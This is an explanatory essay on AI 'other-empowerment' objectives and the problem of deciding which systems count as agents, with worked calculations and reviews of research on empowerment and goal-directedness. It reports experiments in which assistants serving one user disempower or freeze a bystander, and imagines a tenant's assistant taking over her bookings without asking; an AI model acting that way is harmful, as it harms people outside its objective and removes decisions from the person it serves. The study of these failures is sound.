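# Which systems count as agents when an AI is built to empower others

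## What does it mean for an AI to empower others?

In research on artificial intelligence, empowerment measures how much a system can affect what happens around it by choosing one action rather than another. Three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire introduced it in 2005 as a general motive for animals and robots, which would, other things being equal, seek positions where their actions make a difference. Later researchers gave AIs the goal of raising someone else's empowerment, usually that of a person the AI assists. This goal is called an other-empowerment objective. Many things act on the world, including thermostats and companies, so anyone who builds such an AI needs a rule for which systems count as agents.

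### Actuators, sensors and channels

The measure treats acting as a kind of signalling. An actuator is the variable through which a system acts on the world, such as a robot's wheels, a finger on a light switch, or the text that a program sends to a server. A sensor is the variable through which a system registers the state of the world, such as an eye or a thermometer. An action can affect a later sensor reading through the rest of the world, which may carry the effect faithfully, distort it, or lose it.

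In information theory, the mathematics of communication, a channel is whatever connects a sender to a receiver. A table of probabilities describes a channel completely by giving, for each signal sent, the chance of each signal received. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) treat an agent's action as the signal sent and its own later sensor reading as the signal received. Their companion paper of the same year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, explains that an agent with a hundred possible actions that all have the same perceived result has no control over the world, while an agent that can reliably bring about either of two states it can tell apart has two options.

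The formula that turns this into a number is

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

Here A is the action, which may be a single act or a sequence of them, and S′ is what happens afterwards (the prime marks the later time). The term p(a) stands for the probabilities with which the system picks each available action. I(A; S′) is the mutual information between action and outcome, or how much knowing one tells you, on average, about the other. It equals H(S′) − H(S′|A), where H is entropy, or uncertainty in bits. (One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss.) This is the uncertainty about the outcome before anyone knows the action, minus the uncertainty left once the action is known. The "max" means taking the largest mutual information over every possible p(a). That value is the channel capacity, the most information an input can pass to an output. Empowerment is the channel capacity from a system's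 actions to what happens afterwards.

Because the formula takes a maximum, it counts options a person never uses. If a woman never opens her window, the option of opening it still counts. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, stress that the quantity concerns how an agent could affect the world, and that the probabilities which achieve the maximum need not resemble the agent's actual behaviour. Some later work drops the maximum. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses "effective empowerment", the mutual information under the person's actual behaviour, largely because a learning system has samples of that behaviour. This measure doesn't count the option of opening the window until she starts using it.

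The 2005 definition takes S′ to be the agent's own sensor reading. Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* points out that an agent can control this reading almost perfectly without gaining power over anything else, for example by standing in front of a mirror or typing into a program that echoes every line. Later authors often take S′ to be the future state of the world instead, which largely avoids this problem.

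### Two cases worked through

If a lift has four buttons and each reliably sends it to a different floor, we know the floor once we know the button. H(S′|A) is therefore zero, and the mutual information is just H(S′), the uncertainty about the floor. That uncertainty is greatest, at log₂ 4 or 2 bits, when all four floors are equally likely. Forty buttons, ten for each floor, would still give 2 bits, because the extra buttons don't lead to any new floors. Salge and colleagues state that, in general, when every action has one definite outcome, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

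Empowerment depends on how far ahead one looks and on what one includes in the outcome. Klyubin and colleagues place an agent on an open grid where it can step in four directions or stay put. It can reach 5 cells in one step (2.32 bits), 13 in two (3.70 bits), and 61 in five (5.93 bits). If they add a box that the agent can push, and the agent's sensor detects the box, five-step empowerment near it rises to as much as 7.79 bits because the agent can also determine where the box ends up. If the sensor detects only the agent's own position, five-step empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without the box.

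Now add unreliability. A switch has two settings, on and off, and one time in ten the light ends up in the opposite state to the one chosen. Knowing the setting no longer settles the outcome. What remains is the uncertainty of a one-in-ten event:

H(0.1) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits

The uncertainty about the light is at most 1 bit, which it reaches when the two settings are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore 1 − H(0.1), or about 0.53 bits, so a fault that occurs one time in ten removes nearly half of the user's empowerment. If the switch failed half the time, empowerment would be zero, because the light would be equally likely to be on or off whatever the user did. If it failed every time, empowerment would be a full bit again, because a user who knows that the switch always does the opposite can still control the light. Channel capacity doesn't account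 for the user having to learn this.

### From one agent to several

Suppose an AI is to raise the empowerment of more than one entity. The simplest objective adds the figures up:

U = the sum of Eᵢ over every i in C

Eᵢ is the empowerment of entity i, calculated with i's actuator in place of A. C is the counted set, the entities whose empowerment enters the AI's objective. The AI then picks the available action with the highest expected U.

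Computing Eᵢ requires an assumption about what everyone else will do, because one person's channel runs through a world in which others are also acting. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) states that the single-agent formula does not extend directly to several interacting agents. A plain sum also counts every bit equally, whoever holds it, so *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) replaces it with an aggregate that favours the less powerful. Even with these problems addressed, the calculation cannot be done without C, the set of entities that i ranges over. In published systems, the designers simply name the humans at the start.

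Leaving someone out of C can reduce their empowerment. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) built small grid worlds containing a user, a bystander and an assistant that can move boxes. They trained the assistant to raise only the user's empowerment, then compared the bystander's empowerment with its level under a reference assistant, such as one acting at random. The bystander ended up worse off in 27 to 96 per cent of the generated environments, depending on the conditions. The assistant had not been told to obstruct anyone, but boxes and corridors were scarce and its score did not count the bystander's losses. Yang and colleagues measured effective empowerment and used simulated humans following fixed policies (rules for turning observations into actions), so the percentages are weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real office. The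 results do show that an assistant can disempower a bystander without malice or an unusual setting.

### Why people propose such objectives

Empowering people is attractive because the AI would not have to find out what each person wants. The usual approach to assistance is to infer a person's goal from what she does and then help her reach it, which goes wrong when the inference is wrong.

*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) simulated a person surrounded by blocks too heavy to move, with an assistant that could move the blocks but did not know the person's goal. When the assistant inferred the goal from two candidates, one of them correct, the person walled in at the centre of the grid reached it in every trial, after 2.57 steps on average. Success fell to 50 per cent when every open cell was a candidate, and to 55 per cent when there were two candidates but neither was the true goal.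 In the typical failure, the assistant put a block on the goal, and the simulated person then stood next to it, unable to do anything that might have corrected the mistake. An assistant that maximised the person's empowerment needed no list of goals, and the person arrived every time, though more slowly, in 4.8 steps. Inference is therefore the better method when the goals are few and known, as Du and colleagues say.

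Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) later applied the idea to language models in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. They trained a coding assistant to fill in the predictable stretch of a program and stop where the programmer faces a real decision, without trying to work out what the program is for. In a user study, the 18 participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78 per cent of the time. It also made 38 per cent fewer suggestions, so they may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less.

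Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, avoid learning individuals' current goals because, they argue, human preferences change, can't be determined by observation, and can't be predicted with certainty. They measure power differently, by how many possible goals a person could attain, but their motive is the same. Cannell makes the strongest claim, that a safe AI doesn't need a detailed model of human values because more power to act is useful for nearly any goal a person might have, including goals they haven't formed yet. A reader objected that such an AI would have people accumulate resources and never spend them, and Cannell conceded that long planning horizons favour saving over spending.

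In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) prove that an assistant that maximises empowerment without regard to goals can choose an interface that gives a person broad influence over things irrelevant to any goal she might have, rather than one that would let her attain all of those goals. For example, a panel that produces 1,024 patterns of coloured light in a lobby is worth 10 bits, while a heating control with four working settings is worth 2, yet someone who is cold would prefer the heating control. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that empowerment alone is a safe objective for an AI.

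### A building with five candidates

Suppose someone adopts the simple sum anyway, for an AI that manages a block of flats. The AI runs the heating and lifts, controls the locks, and keeps the calendar for the shared rooms. Its objective is U, and five entities in the building might belong in C.

A tenant on the third floor adjusts her radiators, lets herself in and out, books the laundry room and complains when the lift is slow. Her language-model assistant reads her email, writes to the building AI on her behalf, and sometimes settles a matter before she knows about it. A booking script, a few lines of code long, requests the same laundry slot every Sunday at midnight and, if that slot is taken, requests the next one. A thermostat in the stairwell reads the temperature and opens or shuts a valve. A tenants' association meets once a month, votes on the house rules and spends a small repair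 fund. It can act only through people, so its treasurer signs the cheques.

All five have something that serves as an actuator, and what they do with it affects what happens in the building. Suppose the AI can make one improvement this month. It could unlock more of the shared rooms, giving the tenant eight places to go instead of four, which would raise that part of her empowerment from 2 bits to 3. Or it could replace the two-position stairwell valve with one that has sixteen positions, each giving a distinguishable flow of heat. That would raise the thermostat's empowerment from 1 bit to 4, even if its circuit never used the other fourteen positions, because the formula is based on what an actuator could do. If C contains only the tenant, the AI unlocks the rooms. If C also contains the thermostat, the AI replaces the valve, because that adds 3 bits while unlocking the rooms adds 1.

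Hardly anyone would count the valve as an agent. The assistant and the association are harder to classify. The assistant writes in the tenant's name and chooses its own words. The association has more say over the building than any single resident, though it is made up entirely of residents. Even the script pursues a goal in a sense, since it keeps trying until it gets a slot. Which of the five should the AI count as agents?

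## Why can the measure of empowerment not decide who the agents are?

Empowerment cannot determine which of the five candidates are agents because it is a property of a channel, and the same channel can have a person, a circuit or a coin at its sending end. The building AI could use its existing formula to compute the empowerment of everything in the building that has an actuator, and count as an agent whatever scores above zero or some modest threshold. But a given channel would get the same score whatever was sending through it, so the designers would still need a separate theory of agency.

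### What the maximum leaves out

Suppose a lamp in the lobby follows a two-position switch perfectly. On Monday the tenant works the switch. On Tuesday a machine flips a fair coin every minute and sets the switch to "on" for heads and "off" for tails. On Wednesday a thermostat sets it to "on" below 5 degrees, as a frost warning, and "off" otherwise.

The switch positions are the same on all three days, and so are their effects on the lamp. The formula uses nothing else, so empowerment is 1 bit each day, reached when p(a) gives "on" and "off" equal probability.

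Yet the three set the switch in different ways. The tenant has reasons for wanting the lamp on or off. The thermostat's rule dictates one position on a freezing night and the other on a mild one, so it never has a choice. The coin machine has no purpose, but it is the only one of the three that uses the channel's full capacity, because its behaviour happens to match the p(a) that achieves the maximum.

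An early step in calculating empowerment removes the difference between agents and other systems. Salge and colleagues define the channel by intervention, which means the experimenter sets the actuator from outside and records what follows, instead of watching what the actuator does when left alone. This is the right way to measure influence, because things that merely happen together can otherwise look like cause and effect. For example, a tenant who always comes home as the street lamps light doesn't control the lamps. But setting the actuator from outside disconnects it from whatever normally sets it. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) describes the inputs as "freely chosen, disconnected from the sensor input". The connection from sensor to actuator is nearly all there is to a thermostat, so removing it leaves only a switch.

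Empowerment's breadth suits its original purpose. Salge and colleagues wanted a measure that applies to any system we can describe with probabilities and that stays comparable even if a creature's body changes completely. They mention money in a bank account, social status among chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium as cases it should treat alike. That breadth makes it a poor test of which systems are agents, since most things should fail such a test.

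Raising the threshold doesn't help. The sixteen-position valve has 4 bits of empowerment and the tenant's eight rooms give her 3, so any threshold low enough to include her also includes the valve. Empowerment also changes with circumstances in a way that being an agent presumably doesn't. If the lift breaks and her front door jams, the tenant's empowerment falls towards zero, and she would stop counting as an agent just when she most needs help. Salge and colleagues write that, from the empowerment perspective, having none is equivalent to the agent's death. That may be a sensible assumption for a robot to make about itself, since it gives the robot a reason to avoid traps. But if the same assumption decided who counts as an agent, it would exclude anyone locked in a room.

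### Using actual behaviour instead

Effective empowerment, which drops the maximum, would not fix the problem. How the system sets its input would then affect the measure, but in the wrong direction.

Mutual information between action and outcome can't exceed the uncertainty about the action. The coin machine therefore keeps its full bit, and a machine with a biased coin that lands heads one time in ten gets H(0.1), or about 0.47 bits. The thermostat, on a night known to be freezing, gets zero because its action is certain. If the tenant always turns the lamp on when she comes in after dark, her effective empowerment at that moment is also zero. The measure is higher for systems whose actions are harder to predict, and a person who knows what she wants may be quite easy to predict.

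Averaging over situations makes her score positive again, but it does the same for the thermostat. If the temperature is below 5 degrees half the time, the lamp is on half the time, and the thermostat's score returns to 1 bit.

Another possible repair is to let later actions depend on what has happened so far, as they do in real agents. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version that counts the whole sequence of states instead of only the last one. Over ten settings of the switch, the lamp can go through 2¹⁰ different sequences, so whoever works the switch has 10 bits of empowerment. But the score is now the maximum over every possible policy that reacts to the past, so the thermostat's own policy, which also reacts to what it senses, still makes no difference to its score.

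### Whose sensor records the result?

So far S′ has been the state of the lamp. In the 2005 definition, S′ is a reading on the entity's own sensor, which brings the entity back into the calculation.

A radiator valve that is opened and shut by a clock, with no sensor in the mechanism, has no reading for its actions to affect. If S′ has to be the valve's own reading, it has only one possible value, so H(S′) and the valve's empowerment are both zero. If S′ is instead the temperature of the room, and the valve's two positions lead to two distinguishable temperatures, the valve has 1 bit of empowerment. The coin machine has no sensor either, so its empowerment also falls from 1 bit to zero when S′ has to be the machine's own reading.

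Measuring empowerment at a thing's own sensor probably makes the best case for the measure as a test of agency, since the thing must then register its own effects. But the thermostat in the stairwell still passes. Suppose its sensor distinguishes only "below 18 degrees" from "18 or above", and an hour with the valve open reliably brings the stairwell to 18 or above, while an hour with it shut leaves it below. The thermostat then has 1 bit of empowerment on its own sensor. The coin machine also regains its 1 bit if somebody glues on a photocell that detects the lamp. The photocell doesn't have to be connected to the coin, because the formula requires only that the reading depend on the action. The measurement would cut any wire from the sensor back to the actuator anyway.

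The same condition excludes influence that people care about. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a primer on measures of this kind, describes a robot that can push a box but has no sensor for the box's location, so it can't perceive what its pushing does. Likewise, the measure would not count a tenant's ability to open the street door from her flat for a visitor if she could neither see nor hear the door.

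Whoever applies the measure therefore has to decide which effects count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* makes this choice explicit by giving each agent a matrix that selects parts of the future state. Selecting the whole state gives the world-state version. In the paper's main experiments, the matrix selects one angle for each agent.

### Whom existing systems count

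If the measure doesn't pick out the agents, its users have to, and most of them have done so by naming a human.

Salge and Polani wanted to replace Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the science-fiction rules that forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them and to protect itself. They object that a robot cannot work out what a word like "harm" means, and that even lawyers disagree about it. They propose computing empowerment from several perspectives, including the robot's and the human's, as a stand-in for self-preservation, protection of the human partner and responsiveness to what the human does. But "human being" in the First Law is also difficult to define, and empowerment offers a substitute only for "harm", since the scenario they describe already specifies that the robot's partner is human.

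Du and colleagues add the human's empowerment, multiplied by a weight, to the assistant's ordinary reward. The task specifies who the human is. In their grid experiment, the "human" was a short program that moved greedily towards a goal, and the assistant assumed only that this program could step into any free neighbouring cell. In their second experiment, real people steered a simulated lunar lander, and the reward used the same empowerment term. If someone had put the building's booking script in the grid with the same moves open to it, the assistant would have given it the same help.

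*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* used the same grid and Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. On the more complex grids, its assistant earned significantly higher rewards than Du's method, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. This is an advance in estimating empowerment, but estimating a channel's capacity more accurately doesn't help identify who is using the channel.

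Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2022), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, trained an assistant to increase the number of choices open to another agent. As Yang and colleagues describe it, the calculation is simpler because it uses only the other agent's states and leaves out its actions. On that description, the measure is even less useful for deciding which systems are agents, because it can be applied to something with no actuator. For example, a wheeled bin that the caretaker can push to any of four courtyards has four possible end states, even though it can't move itself.

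In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, an "altruistic" agent maximises the empowerment of another, explicitly specified agent. The paper lists the choice of target as a tunable parameter, alongside the sensor, the power budget and the planning horizon. It gives no reason for preferring one target to another, and doesn't need one for its purposes. In one experiment, an elastic tendon joins two pendulums, and the right one acts to empower the left. The left then reaches the upright position with less torque than it would need if each maximised its own empowerment. In another, 99 members of a simulated flock maximise the empowerment of one designated leader. They all end up flying one way while the leader flies the other, giving up their own freedom of direction to increase the leader's. Nothing about the leader explains why it was chosen, and the same objective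 also works when the beneficiary is a pendulum.

### The bystander experiment

Yang and colleagues' experiments show most clearly that the designers' label determines whom the AI empowers. In their grids, the user and the bystander ran the same kind of path-planning program. Each headed for its own goal, earned a point on arriving, and then got a new goal at a random open cell. The only relevant difference between them was that the designers had called one the user.

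The grids were five cells by five, and the experimenters calculated empowerment three steps ahead. They generated 100 layouts for each of four levels of assistant ability. On each layout, they compared an assistant trained on the user's empowerment with one trained to infer the user's goal and serve it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under an assistant acting at random.

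| What the assistant could do | Trained on the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The extreme figure of 96 per cent is thus for goal inference, while the range for assistants with an other-empowerment objective is 27 to 56 per cent. The gap between the objectives is small enough to be chance in the first two rows but not in the last two.

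Yang and colleagues suggest an explanation for the last row. The goal-inferring assistant may treat the bystander's movements as noise that interferes with the user's goal, and freezing the bystander removes that noise. The other assistant assumes the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it already accounts for those movements and gains less by stopping them. If that is right, the bystander fared better because of this modelling assumption, since the objective gave the bystander's options no value in either case.

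In one layout, the bystander, who is outside the counted set, starts in a corner behind a box. The assistant could move the box at any time but learns to leave it there, because the user's goal never appears in that corner.

Unlike most of the others, Yang and colleagues give a reason for serving one party. They are studying personal assistants, which work for one person in places that others share. In a preliminary test, they also had the assistant count the bystander's empowerment, with the same weight as the user's. Among 106 layouts in which the user-only assistant had disempowered the bystander, this joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user collected significantly less reward. They write that choosing the weights is hard, with "no ground truth as to who to prioritize". An assistant that counts bystanders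 also needs to know which actions each of them can take.

### A measure that starts from goals

Heitzig and Potham's measure comes closest to depending on who is acting, because it uses a model of how a person behaves when she pursues each of her possible goals. The 2025 version starts with the probability that she would attain each goal if she pursued it, raises each probability to a power (they favour two), adds the results, and takes the base-2 logarithm of the sum.

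In the lobby lamp example, the two possible goals are "on" and "off". The tenant can attain either for certain, so she has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. The coin machine would attain each goal half the time, whichever one it was meant to pursue, which gives log₂(¼ + ¼), or −1. The thermostat on a freezing night always produces "on" and never "off", which gives log₂(1 + 0), or zero. Channel capacity gave all three the same score, but this measure separates them in what seems to be the right order.

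The measure can do so only because somebody has already specified what the tenant and the thermostat would each do in pursuit of each goal. We could equally say that the thermostat pursues "off" whenever someone turns its dial down far enough. Then it attains both goals for certain and has 1 bit, like the tenant. Ruling out this description requires a reason to say that the thermostat's goal stays fixed while the tenant's can change, and the measure doesn't provide one.

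Heitzig and Potham don't offer the measure of empowerment as a test of agency. Both of their papers begin with a robot and a given set of humans, each of whom already has a set of possible goals and a model of behaviour. They defend the duty to empower others and derive most of the formulas from stated principles, but they take the membership of the set as given. The tenants' association could enter only through its members. A footnote in the 2026 paper suggests that one might define the collective power of any group of humans already in the set. Cannell's essay would have an AI empower agency outside itself in general, not only humans, but the AI would still need a way to recognise agency.

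In August 2026, Heitzig and Potham acknowledged the difficulty in a sentence near the end of their conclusion. They wrote that in very large contexts, problems with "the identification of who counts as human are likely to arise", much as they do in welfare theory, the branch of economics that ranks outcomes by how well people fare in them. They mention this problem together with population ethics, which deals with choices that affect how many people there will be.

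They are right that it will arise there, but it can also arise in a small setting. To give the tenant a score, the building AI needs her name on a list and needs to know which actuator is hers. The natural choice is her account in the booking system, which can request any of sixteen laundry slots, so its capacity is 4 bits. Suppose her language-model assistant gradually takes over the bookings and stops asking her first. The account can still request any of the sixteen slots, so its capacity is still 4 bits. An AI that counted only the tenant would measure no loss.

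## Can agents be recognised by how well goals predict their behaviour?

A system's goals show up in how its actions depend on what it senses, which empowerment does not measure. One way to test for agency is therefore to assume that a system has goals and see how well that assumption predicts its behaviour. Researchers have developed numerical versions of this test, and in simple cases the results mostly match intuition. The results also depend heavily on which goals and rival explanations the tester thought to include.

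### Dennett's stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance relies on what the thing is made of and the laws of physics. A cook uses it to predict what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The design stance assumes that the thing will work as its designers intended, whatever it is made of. Most people use it to predict when an alarm clock will ring. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given where it is and what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want. You then predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

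On Dennett's view, to have beliefs and desires is to be reliably predictable in this way. He admits that the stance seems to fit anything. We could say that a lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, and we would correctly predict that it stays put. He rules the lectern out because the stance gives us no prediction that we didn't already have. We knew that the lectern wouldn't move, and we picked its beliefs to match. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) shows that some such reading, possibly a trivial one, exists for every system, which makes it more important that a goal predict something a plainer description would miss.

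A thermostat barely qualifies as an agent. Dennett calls it a "degenerate" case, to which we might grant half a dozen beliefs (that the room is too cold, that the boiler is on) and fewer desires. Even that is generous, because the same mechanism with different attachments could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it is specifically about heat. He then imagines enabling it to see shivering occupants, hear complaints, understand some geography, and buy fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do unchanged. There is no point at which a mechanism suddenly becomes a believer, and he concludes that the differences are of degree, though very great.

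A later essay of his presents the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) explains why it is a borderline case. "If the temperature is below the setting, start heating" and "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict the same behaviour. A falling stone is easier to classify, because Newton's laws explain why it follows a parabola and "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is at the other extreme. The network can choose strong moves without searching ahead, so it is purely reactive, but "it wants to win at Go" is a much shorter description than the mechanical one, which would be a vast list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

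*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, by the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, adds a condition that would separate the thermostat from an animal. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to many different sensory inputs. Probably no single physiological explanation covers all of those behaviours and no others, but the goal of getting food does cover them. In a thermostat, one mechanism covers every case that the goal would.

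Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but how well it then predicts is a matter of fact, so agency is not just a matter of the observer's ignorance. Dennett imagines Martians who know enough physics to predict a stockbroker's every movement without attributing any beliefs to him. He argues that they would still miss a real pattern, because the broker could order 500 shares of General Motors with countless different movements of finger and voice, and the market would respond to all of them in the same way.

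### Agents against devices

Orseau and colleagues calculate which stance to take towards a system. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. The first treats the system as a device and maps its inputs directly to its outputs. The second treats it as an agent that tries to maximise some function, usually called a utility function, and works out from that function what the agent should do.

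The observer has a record of what the system sensed and did. For the device side, the observer finds the probability of the recorded behaviour under each mapping in a chosen class, then averages these probabilities, giving more weight to mappings that seemed more plausible beforehand. This average is called a mixture.

The calculation for agents takes more steps. For each candidate goal, the observer computes which actions would have been best at every step. To allow for mistakes, the observer assumes that an agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Because ε is unknown, the observer averages over its possible values, and then over the goals. Inferring goals from behaviour in this way is called inverse reinforcement learning. It is normally used to find the most likely goal, but here the observer wants to know whether goals explain the behaviour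 at all.

With equal prior odds on the two kinds of description, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(device) + M(agent))

where M(agent) and M(device) are the probabilities that the two mixtures give to the recorded behaviour.

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving up, down, left and right in a walled grid with four coloured balloons. Their devices react only to the kind of cell in front of them and their own last move, which gives 24 possible situations with four responses to each, or about 10¹⁴ deterministic devices. Their agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon. The experimenters chose the triangle's path, so it had no goals of its own in any of the runs.

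The results below are negative log likelihoods, −ln of the probability that a mixture assigned to the path. Lower is better. A perfect prediction scores zero, and guessing uniformly among four moves adds 1.39 per step.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.53 | 72.04 |
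| Followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

Because the prior odds are equal, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the final odds. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the gap was 6.85, so the odds that it was an agent were exp(6.85), or about 940 to 1. The roundabout trip gave higher odds, about 98,000 to 1, although the triangle wasted 30 steps. That balloon was hard to reach, which Orseau and colleagues say made up for the poor route. For the random run, the odds were 12 to 1 that the triangle was a device, but neither description predicted its moves well, since plain guessing would have scored 138.6.

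The wall-following run is less conclusive than its scores suggest. A spectator might well say that the triangle wants to avoid walls. Orseau and colleagues answer that the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains the path without any intention. They may be right, but their calculation didn't compare the two explanations, because avoiding walls was not among the four goals.

### A change of mind

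In one more run, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it, and went to another. The device mixture scored 64.5. The agent mixture scored 92.1 if the agent had to keep a single goal throughout, and 30.3 if it could switch.

With one fixed goal, the odds are about a trillion to 1 that the triangle is a device. If the goal can switch, the odds are about 700 trillion to 1 that the triangle is an agent. The switching model doesn't need the time of the switch as an input. It assigns a probability of 1/(t + 1) to a switch at step t. If no switch happens, allowing for one worsens the score by at most ln(t + 1), or about 4 after 50 steps.

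A tenant who sets out for the laundry room, remembers that she has a visitor and turns back to the street door is behaving like the triangle. An AI whose model of agents allows only one goal at a time could classify her as a device. The calculation would not reveal the error, because Bayes' rule only compares the descriptions it is given, and when both are poor, the less poor one can still come out as more probable by a trillion to 1.

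One remedy is to stop choosing the descriptions by hand. Orseau and colleagues consider admitting every device that a computer program can describe, with a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ) for a program ℓ bits long, so that short programs count for more. But a program can also contain a planner and a goal. Every agent can then also be described as a device, with a program longer by at most the length of the planner, so the odds can never favour the agent description by more than the weight lost to that extra length. They therefore suggest a prior that also penalises computing time, which lowers the weight of devices that plan. The agent description's own planning is not penalised, however, so everything may start to look like an agent. To offset this, they suggest penalising the agent description further, for example by doubling the penalty for the length of a goal. The odds therefore partly reflect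 how the observer sets these penalties, and the paper calls its probability of agency subjective.

### A rock that fits a pipe

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that the method of Orseau and colleagues may wrongly classify a rock as an agent if it happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, because the method considers only what a system actually does. Such a rock is ideal for reducing the flow of water, but only by accident. Kenton and colleagues also object that the method fails for systems with very few possible behaviours. If a system only ever makes one yes-or-no choice, a direct description of its behaviour is already about as short as any description can be, so describing it by a goal can't make the description shorter.

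I think the rock is the weaker of the two objections, at least against the Bayesian version. The hypothesis that the rock stays where it is predicts its behaviour perfectly and is no more complicated than the hypothesis that it wants to block the pipe. The odds between them should therefore be about even, as they would be for Dennett's lectern, though even odds of being an agent are still rather high for a rock.

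The objection about few behaviours is harder to answer, because the stairwell thermostat's valve has only two positions. Kenton and colleagues would ask instead whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects.

### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt, two of the people who raised the rock objection, later helped develop a graded measure that is relevant to both problems. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of cells. Cheese lies to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on, and it moves left or right. The measure is meant to capture how well the goal of getting the cheese predicts that move.

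A goal alone doesn't give probabilities, because a mouse might pursue the cheese well or badly. For every level of success that the mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random behaviour that achieves it. This is the principle of maximum entropy, and its purpose is to avoid assuming anything beyond the goal and the level of success. For a single decision, the predicted behaviour is

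π(d | s) = exp(β · U(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · U(d′, s))

Here s is what the mouse observes, d is its move, U(d, s) is the utility it can expect from that move, and the sum runs over every available move d′. The number β says how rational the mouse is. At zero it moves at random, at large values it nearly always makes the better move, and at negative values it tends to make the worse one. The score is then

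MEG = max over β of the average of [log π(d | s) − log(1/n)]

where n is the number of available moves and the average is over what the mouse actually does. MEG stands for maximum-entropy goal-directedness. It measures how much better the goal predicts the mouse than guessing does. With several decisions, the terms add up, and U takes account of what comes later.

If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best value of β gives an average log probability of −0.50. Guessing gives −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. These are natural logarithms, so 0.69 is one bit.

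A mouse that goes the wrong way one time in ten scores 0.37 nats (0.53 bits), the same as the faulty light switch. The mouse's errors come between what it observes and what it does, whereas the switch's errors came between the action and the world.

### What the new measure changes

The score ranges from zero, for random behaviour, to the sum over all decisions of the logarithm of the number of available actions. A rock that can do only one thing scores zero, because log 1 is zero. That result depends on how we describe the rock. If we treated its diameter as a choice from a hundred possible sizes, a goal that predicted the size perfectly would give it the maximum score. Systems with few actions get low scores but aren't ruled out as agents. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal over chance, and one yes-or-no choice can't provide much.

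MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system scores zero for any goal it has no power to affect, and that the scale of the utility function doesn't affect the score. A cruder method, which holds β fixed, would give a mouse that always gets the cheese a higher score if we doubled the cheese's value. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores 0.69 for the goal of getting it, because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They mention that a minus sign would fix this, but leave it out for simplicity.

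If nobody knows the goal, the tester picks some target variables and takes the highest score that any utility function over those variables achieves. If the target variable is whether the mouse gets cheese, the tester needs to try only three cases, in which the mouse likes cheese, dislikes it, or is indifferent.

The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent has to get from the top left corner to the top right without falling off a cliff along the top edge. On each move, there is a 30% chance that wind blows the agent one square further up than its move would take it. MacDermott and colleagues scored each policy twice, once against the environment's actual reward and once against the best utility function found with a small neural network.

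They first varied how often the policy departed from optimal play. At a randomness setting of 0.1, the scores were 2.4 against the actual reward and 26.1 against the best function found. At 0.5, the scores fell to 0.20 and 2.9, and at 0.9 both were below 0.1.

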